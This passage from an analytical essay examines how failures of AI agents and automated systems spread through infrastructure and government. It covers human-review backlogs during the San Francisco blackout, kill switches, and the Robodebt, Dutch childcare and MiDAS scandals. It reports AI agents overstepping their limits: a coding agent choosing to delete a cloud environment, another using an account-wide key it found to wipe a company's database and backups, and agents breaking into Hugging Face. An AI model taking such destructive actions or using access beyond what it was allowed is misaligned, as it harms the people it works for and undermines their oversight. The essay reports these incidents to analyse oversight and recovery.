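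Checks between agents could have the same effect. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) propose checkpoints where one part of a system rejects output from another if it seems too uncertain, and sends it to a person or a fallback. If such checks stopped three in ten failures from spreading, an R of 1.2 would fall to 0.84, and the expected total would be about six failures. But checks for uncertainty would miss mistakes made with high confidence. Xing and Lin also suggest saving money and energy by checking less when the risk seems low. This is a dangerous approach in infrastructure, because the first minutes of a cascade can look like normal operation.

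Researchers have not yet measured R for AI agents in working infrastructure. Financial regulators already run joint exercises that could provide a first estimate if they included utilities and public agencies. The organisers could make one organisation's agent fail in a realistic copy of the system, count how many others failed as a result, and then repeat the exercise with rule-based programs in place of the agents. If R were 0.5 with the programs and 0.9 with the agents, the expected total number of failures, including the first, would rise from two to ten, and regulators would know which connections to cut first.

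## Whether people can stop and reverse a failure

Knowing which connections to cut helps only if somebody notices the failure in time and has the authority to cut them. Recovery has four stages, and an organisation can be good at one of them and hopeless at another:

1. Noticing that something is wrong.
2. Stopping the system, or the part of it that is doing harm.
3. Working without it, by hand or with a fallback.
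4. Undoing the harm it has already done.

Delays in the first two stages lengthen the fourth. Suppose the bank's agent in the invented case starts wrongly holding 2,000 payments an hour at midnight. Staff notice at 7 am and take half an hour to find a manager who can switch it off. By then it has held 15,000 payments, and if staff can release 1,000 an hour, they need 15 hours to release them all. If an alarm had alerted staff at 1 am and they had taken the same half hour to find a manager, the agent would have held 3,000 payments, which they could have released in three hours. A faster off switch would have prevented at most half an hour of wrong decisions, so the bank would do better to spend its money on the alarm.

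Some bankers doubt that they could manage even the first two stages. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey that asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. About 34% picked kill switches, which shut an AI system down, and 38% picked reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates the problem, because a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US agency that insures bank deposits, told American Banker that most institutions haven't defined what abnormal behaviour by their AI would look like. A bank might therefore have a kill switch but not know when to use it.

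AI companies can be slow to notice too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI didn't find out for a week. Some of the experts in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* blame lax security or negligence.

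### When every agent asks for help at once

A common safeguard is to have an agent ask a person whenever it is unsure. This works well as long as the agents are unsure at different times. Suppose an organisation runs 3,000 agents, which together send 1,500 requests an hour to staff who can handle 3,000 an hour. The staff are idle half the time, so a manager might well think there are too many of them.

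Then a shock, such as a change in the law that presents every agent with an unfamiliar form, raises requests to 30,000 an hour for ten minutes. Staff answer 500 of the 5,000 requests that arrive, leaving a backlog of 4,500. When demand returns to normal, staff can answer 3,000 requests an hour, but 1,500 new ones arrive each hour, so the backlog takes three hours to clear. If staff answer requests in order, the last agent to ask during the shock waits an hour and a half.

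The time to clear a backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of requests staff can handle minus the number that normally arrive. The table shows the effect of employing more or fewer staff.

| Requests staff can handle per hour | Share of staff time normally in use | Backlog after ten minutes | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 25% | 4,000 | 53 minutes |
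| 3,000 | 50% | 4,500 | 3 hours |
| 2,000 | 75% | 4,667 | 9 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 94% | 4,733 | 47 hours |

The backlog is nearly the same in every row, but the recovery time differs. If a third of the staff were cut, lowering capacity from 3,000 requests an hour to 2,000, nobody would notice on an ordinary day, but recovery would take three times as long.

The effect of a backlog also depends on whether an agent can do other work while it waits. The example assumes it can, as when an agent at a benefits office puts a doubtful claim aside and starts on the next one, but a driverless car at a junction can't do this. If each of 3,000 cars could have only one request outstanding, the backlog could never exceed 3,000, but if it reached that number, every car would have stopped.

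Staff could recover much faster by answering similar requests together. If all 4,500 requests are about the same form, one decision can settle them all. The organisation needs software that groups similar requests and a person with the authority to answer for the whole group. However, a wrong answer would also apply to all 4,500 requests.

Sharma and Pursiainen match the kind of human oversight to the task. They would let software act alone where people are too slow, as in balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, and have people supervise routine operation and step in when needed. When a service is being restored after a failure, they want a person to approve each high-consequence action beforehand. This is sensible because a wrong step could make the failure worse, but restoration is also when requests for approval are likely to pile up. They acknowledge that stress and too much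 information impair people's judgment in a crisis, and recommend simulation-based training and exercises. Staff would need to practise with thousands of requests arriving at once, however, and an exercise in which one agent fails would not prepare them for that.

### The San Francisco power cut

A backlog similar to the hypothetical one occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added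 to the congestion.

According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave a California regulator, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

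The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's figures. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, so the cars hindered the response to the original failure.

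City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline supports that, because the company had reason to expect trouble even if it couldn't predict how many cars would request help at once. The first traffic signals went dark about five hours before the surge in requests for help, and Waymo had started calling some cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

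At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had for its fleet. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already reported in February that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio could easily be enough on a normal day.

More staff alone might not have solved the problem. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is 400th in the queue for an answer, the five cars behind it still can't move, even if they are answered first.

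Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals surge. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This removes some human checks in the conditions Waymo introduced them for. Waymo can defend the change with its cars' record at thousands of dead signals. A benefits office whose agent had never seen the new form would have no such record, so telling the agent to stop asking would be reckless.

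The power cut is good evidence that a shared shock can overwhelm human oversight of autonomous systems, even when each system cautiously requests help. It is weaker evidence of a risk that only AI creates, because simple rule-based machines that stopped and requested help would also have created a backlog of requests. The failure was also fairly small. It lasted hours and involved one company's cars, and most people in San Francisco had other ways to travel.

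### Outages attributed to AI agents

When an AI agent is involved in an outage, the company often disputes that the agent caused it. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deal with a problem and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

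Amazon blames the interruption on user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says it received no customer inquiries about it. Computing, storage and databases kept working throughout. The company has since begun requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

Both accounts could be right. Somebody gave the agent too much access, which was a governance failure whatever the agent then did, and the agent used that access to delete the environment. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Any tool or person could have been given too much access, but an ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if a programmer had included that step.

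Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about whether there was a second incident. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Decoder. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the newspaper had reported that Amazon acknowledged a second incident, so they may partly disagree about what counts as affecting AWS.

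In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

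By Amazon's account, the tool only gave advice, the lowest of the four levels of control, and a person made the change. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't help much if that person can't tell good advice from bad. Amazon also admits that its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have.

The clearest case of an agent doing damage by itself came on 24 April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and some rental firms couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

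Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found a digital key on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, and used it to send a command that deleted the data immediately. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway eventually recovered all the data and has extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the one the agent used.

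The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted about 30 hours. Nobody could have stopped the agent in time, so a kill switch would have been useless. A key with narrower access could have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. For fast, destructive actions, organisations should probably focus more on limiting what an agent can do than on stopping it quickly.

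None of these three cases stopped an essential service. So far they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that agents will fail locally and that people will repair the damage. But they happened at software companies that employ many engineers or could call on a supplier that had kept the data, and a small water company might have neither.

AI also gets blamed for failures it had little to do with. Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its November 2026 outage and traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The newspaper says AI can contribute to outages indirectly, because AI tools find security flaws that organisations then rush to patch, and the rush can cause new faults. A defect that stays hidden for months is hard to reverse,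 because engineers can't simply return to the previous day's version.

### Whether staff can still do the work

While engineers repair an agent, somebody has to do its job, and people who rarely do a job may get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

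Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study compared patients from different months, so it can't show that AI caused the difference. The clinics also performed more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, with and without AI) than in the earlier one (795). Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had no effect on their skills.

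The result applies only loosely to infrastructure. The doctors were still doing colonoscopies all the time, but their ability to spot something on a screen without a prompt seems to have weakened. A grid operator who watches for unusual readings has a similar task and might lose the same kind of attention. But reinstating a benefit claim depends more on knowing the rules and the software, which a former caseworker could probably relearn in a few days from good instructions.

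In other ways, infrastructure staff could be worse off than the doctors. A clerk who hasn't released a payment by hand for three years has had no practice in that time, and the screens may have changed. But some operators of dangerous equipment train regularly for emergencies they seldom see, which the doctors in the study had no particular reason to do.

Loss of skill also makes the effect of losing staff worse. The benefits office that cut its ten caseworkers to two already needed five weeks instead of one to correct 1,000 claims. If lack of practice also slowed each of the two from 20 claims a day to 16, the office would need more than six weeks. An office could measure the slowdown by having its staff work without the agent for a day every few months and timing them. It would lose some output on those days, but it would learn in advance how fast it could recover from a failure.

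### Stopping a system that others depend on

Even a well-staffed organisation may hesitate to switch off an agent in the middle of its work. Meghji points out that shutting down an AI system that is processing payments is itself an operational incident if there is no fallback. He recommends that the bank first slow the system, then restrict what it can do, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank also has to decide beforehand who can stop the system, what should trigger the decision and who will tell customers and the regulator.

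The cost of stopping a system affects how sure people need to be that it is failing. Suppose that halting a country's payment agents for an hour costs $10 million, while letting a real fault run for that hour costs $200 million. To minimize the expected cost, an official should halt them whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%. But if the official acts right at that threshold, 19 out of 20 halts will turn out to be unnecessary, and few officials would keep their jobs with that record. Officials will probably wait for better evidence, and any real fault will do more damage in the meantime.

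With a good fallback, the official could halt the agents sooner. If halting them cost only $1 million because payments continued by another route, it would be worthwhile even at a 0.5% chance of a fault. False alarms would be more frequent, but each would cost much less. An organisation that lets its fallback decay therefore also makes halting the agents harder to justify.

The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate how AI agents trade. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested that this research could explore whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

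The five-second pause of 2010 is an encouraging precedent, but a faulty model could take hours or days to diagnose. If all trading stopped for that long, a pension fund couldn't sell shares to pay its members, and nobody would know what the shares were worth. Stopping only the AI agents would let everyone else trade, but it would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose agents placed 70 of 100 buy orders and 60 of 100 sell orders. Without them, 30 buy orders would face 40 sell orders, and the price could fall further. A market-wide switch would also attract attackers, since anyone who gained control of it could close the market.

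Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her model is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022 to keep bank branches working through wartime blackouts. She suggested completely separate backup systems for key firms, or plans to rebuild core systems from scratch, which Bailey later suggested too. She was mainly discussing cyberattacks, but all of these measures would also help after an AI agent failed.

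Unlike a kill switch, a takeover would address the third stage of recovery, working without the failed system. If the bank in the invented case froze its customers' wages, another bank could let them withdraw a small amount of cash each day while staff sorted out the held payments. The second bank would need a current, correct record of the customers' balances, and the two banks would need to have agreed who bears the loss if someone withdraws money that isn't theirs. The second bank would also have to pay for capacity that it might not use for years, mainly to benefit a competitor. Few banks would do that unless a regulator required it or paid for it.

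The arrangement would work best if only one bank failed. If forty of a hundred equally large banks failed together, each of the remaining sixty would have to serve two thirds of another bank's customers as well as its own. Any of the sixty that ran the same model as the failed banks might soon need rescuing too.

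## How long failures in government systems stay hidden

One bank can take over from another only after somebody notices the failure. When customers can't get their wages, the failure is hard to miss because they phone the bank. When a government office makes wrong decisions, its staff may not notice, because letters still go out on time and the managers' figures look normal.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10 million decisions a year, and a software flaw makes 1% of them wrong. If nobody finds the flaw for three years, 300,000 decisions will be wrong. If the software crashed instead, the minister would know the same day. The crash would delay about 27,000 decisions for each day the software was down, so it would have to last eleven days to affect as many people, and most of them would still eventually get the right decision.

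Complaints may not reveal a flaw in an agency's software. Suppose the software makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If 5% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 1% of the people with correct ones do, the agency gets 5,000 appeals a year because of the flaw and 99,000 for other reasons. Even if every justified appeal succeeds, the agency wins about 95% of its cases, and its managers could easily take that as proof that the software works.

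Checking a random sample would work better. In a sample of 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer should find about ten wrong ones. But the reviewer has to compare each decision with the law and the facts. If the software's rules are wrong, a reviewer who only checks whether the software followed them will pass every decision.

### Three cases

The best-documented failures of this kind happened in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan. The numbers of people affected in Australia and Michigan come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

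| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recover overpaid welfare | Stop benefit fraud | Find fraud in unemployment claims |
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 | About 2004 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of parents | 49,910 accused of fraud, many of them wrongly |
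| Who raised the alarm | Welfare recipients, journalists and legal aid lawyers | A lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and two MPs | Claimants' lawyers, a congressman and the state auditor |
| Money returned | About A$751 million in refunds, then A$587 million in two settlements | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim | $20.8 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement |

Robodebt took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone spent the first half of a year on benefits with no other income, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the second half. The system would treat them as having earned and hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights before they found the job. People had to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

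Officials had reason to know this was wrong before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that legal advice in 2014 questioned whether averaging was lawful, and that the proposal officials put to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that it did not comply.

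Robodebt's problems were public for most of that time. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about a year and a half after the scheme began. Apart from a pause in early 2017, the scheme continued for almost three more years. Faster action by the people who already knew about the problems would have helped more than faster detection.

The Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare cost themselves, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. Parents lost the benefit without being told why, and many had to repay everything they had ever received. From 2013 the office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and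 officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

Officials used the model to help decide whom to suspect, but people chose the punishment. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment even for small mistakes, and the courts upheld that reading for years. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the judiciary, and found that the hunt for fraud had continued for years "largely unnoticed". The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

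Michigan's system, MiDAS, looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent the claimants a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Supreme Court of Michigan, 2022), the claimants alleged that many people never saw the questionnaires because the agency sent them only to online accounts. One claimant missed the agency's messages because he had stopped using his account once his benefits ended.

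The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 in total. Even so, people appealed in only about 7% of the fraud cases that the state later counted. The state often took the money months or years after the decision, by seizing a tax refund or part of someone's wages. By then the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

The state reviewed the cases that had not been appealed and reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The better-known figure of 93% comes from a smaller review in 2016. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. A mismatch between two records can't establish intent, even when it shows an overpayment.

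A consultancy that advised the agency had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). In hindsight, that reluctance looks like a safeguard, though staff were a weak one once they worked with the system. The state also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator. Investigators may have received different kinds of case, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped.

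Robodebt used simple arithmetic, MiDAS made its fraud findings with fixed decision trees, and the Dutch risk model was an older kind of machine learning, so none of these systems was an AI agent. The cases are good evidence of how institutions behave when software makes or guides many decisions. Whether agents would make such failures more likely needs a separate argument.

### Were these systemic failures?

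Proponents of the systemic-risk argument can point out that software applied one bad rule hundreds of thousands of times. A caseworker who misunderstood how to calculate fortnightly income might have harmed a few hundred people before a colleague noticed. Appeals didn't stop the error from spreading, because an appeal normally corrects one decision and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Officials also trusted the output, or found it convenient to. The Ombudsman should have been an independent check but depended on information from the departments it was investigating.

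On the opposing reading, each failure stayed inside one programme. Australia went on paying pensions during Robodebt, and Michigan's fraud findings didn't stop any other state from paying unemployment benefits. Journalists, lawyers, politicians and courts eventually exposed all three systems, and governments returned much of the money. These failures probably weren't systemic if a systemic failure is one that stops a whole system from doing its job.

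Hidden errors also occur without automation. In Britain, flawed official guidance led staff to wrongly record 26,000 carers as having been overpaid. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) will have to review 200,000 cases to find them, roughly eight for every wrong one, which will take about two years.

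Recovery was harder than the opposing reading suggests, though that reading is right about how far the failures spread. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the second settlement, of A$475 million, on 23 June 2026, almost eleven years after Robodebt began. In Michigan, according to the State of Michigan (2022), the class action could include only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because the law gave claimants six months to sue and they had sued six months after that date. MiDAS had been running since 2013, so some of its victims lost the right to claim damages while the state was still using it, though they could still get refunds.

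### What repayment can't reverse

The Australian government took an average of about A$1,970 from each person who paid a Robodebt debt. A refund with interest might put most things right for someone who borrowed from a relative to pay, but it came too late for others. The official inquiry found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

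Dutch courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the childcare benefit scandal, and by early 2024 children had returned home in only 23 cases, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), published the same month, puts the number removed at over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many children would have stayed at home without the scandal, since some families had other serious problems. But the connection is easy to see in particular cases. The tax office ordered one couple to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care.

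Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to Michigan Public (2017). Legislators quoted by Michigan Building Trades said other families had gone bankrupt or lost their homes, which a refund of the disputed benefits does not restore.

Some of the damage is to trust in government. Van Nispen (2024), the MP who chaired the second Dutch inquiry, said that nothing can repair the feeling that the rule of law did not apply to you. This resembles the slow damage Kasirzadeh describes, though one scandal can't show whether such damage accumulates.

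These harms make the usual measures of recovery misleading. If the agency in the invented example corrected 1,000 decisions each working day, it would finish all 300,000 in about fourteen months. But a child taken into care at six because of one of the first wrong decisions could be ten before the agency corrected it.

### Recent audits of government AI

Recent British audits have mostly examined systems that choose cases for staff to check, not agents that decide cases themselves. In 2025 the National Audit Office reported on a Department for Work and Pensions model for detecting benefit fraud. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud as older methods, according to Polish Express' *Emeryci uznawani przez AI za oszustów w systemie świadczeń*. But it was also about 49 times as likely to refer claimants over 66 for checks as those aged 35 to 44. The department urged caution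 because the numbers were small.

By November 2026 the DWP was testing another model to choose claims for review, with staff making the decisions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21% of such reviews identify a payment error. The existing reviews also do some harm, because nearly four people with correct claims go through one for every error found. A better model could reduce that number.

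AI can also prevent harm. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The DWP estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears.

The British tax authority's attempt to find people claiming child benefit after moving abroad had a much worse result. It suspended payments to 23,794 parents, of whom 17,048 were entitled to them, according to Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, which cites *The Guardian*. About 5,500 cases were still open, so roughly 94% of the settled cases were mistakes. One parent lost the benefit after a child's seizure at check-in made them miss a flight. The scheme relied on matching data and probably involved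 no advanced AI. Its errors were discovered sooner than Michigan's, presumably because parents notice a missing payment more quickly than a message in an old online account.

Outsiders can't easily check most of these systems. In March 2026 the British government's public register had only 125 records of algorithms used by public bodies, and 11 of the records mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

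Financial incentives could also discourage an agency or its supplier from looking for certain errors. In January 2026 the US health programme Medicare began using AI to screen some treatments in six states. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, objects that contractors receive a share of the savings from the treatments they refuse. Unless Medicare penalises wrong refusals, a contractor could profit from them.

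### What agents would change

Robodebt affected one programme because one department had adopted the rule. If forty benefits offices used the same AI model, and the model tended to misread irregular wages, all forty could make a similar mistake without anyone choosing it as a policy. More offices would mean more chances for somebody to notice the flaw. If a lawyer exposed it in one office, the other thirty-nine would have a reason to look for it, but only if they knew they used the same model.

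An agent's reasons could be harder to challenge. Anyone with a payslip could show what was wrong with averaging, and once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could list the debts that depended on it. An agent that weighs the documents in each file may have no single rule for a court to strike down, so the agency might have to decide every case again, as the DWP is doing for the carers. An agent can also write a plausible explanation for a wrong decision, and Reed and colleagues warn that such explanations are unreliable.

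In other ways, an agent is easier to investigate than a caseworker. An auditor can give it the same file a thousand times, changing only the claimant's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. The Dutch tax office's officials couldn't have repeated their decisions like that, and they gave their victims no reasons. But this works only if the agency has kept the original files and the version of the model that made the decisions. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the auditor will be testing a different one.

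AI could also make it practical to check every decision. At ten minutes each, checking 10 million decisions a year by hand would take about 1,000 full-time staff. Suppose a second AI system checked them all first, and flagged 90% of the 100,000 wrong decisions (90,000) and 2% of the correct ones (198,000). About thirty people could review all the flagged decisions, and they would find most of the errors within the year instead of after three years.

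Those thirty people would be essential, because more than two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. An agency that stopped payments automatically whenever the second system raised a flag would repeat the child benefit mistake on a much larger scale. The second system would also have to differ enough from the first that it didn't share its flaws.

Some US states are already trying something similar. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find mistakes in food stamp applications before the benefits go out. States face federal penalties if they overpay or underpay too much, but officials count wrongful refusals separately. A state that wanted to avoid penalties could therefore build a very good checker that never reviewed the applications the state had refused.

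New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 that allows automated decisions on welfare benefits, and PSA (2026), the country's largest trade union, compared the law to Robodebt. Better checking would partly address that concern. But an accurate audit of Robodebt in 2016 would have repeated many of the warnings in the legal advice from two years earlier. To make a difference, the results would have had to go directly to somebody outside the department with the power to stop the scheme.
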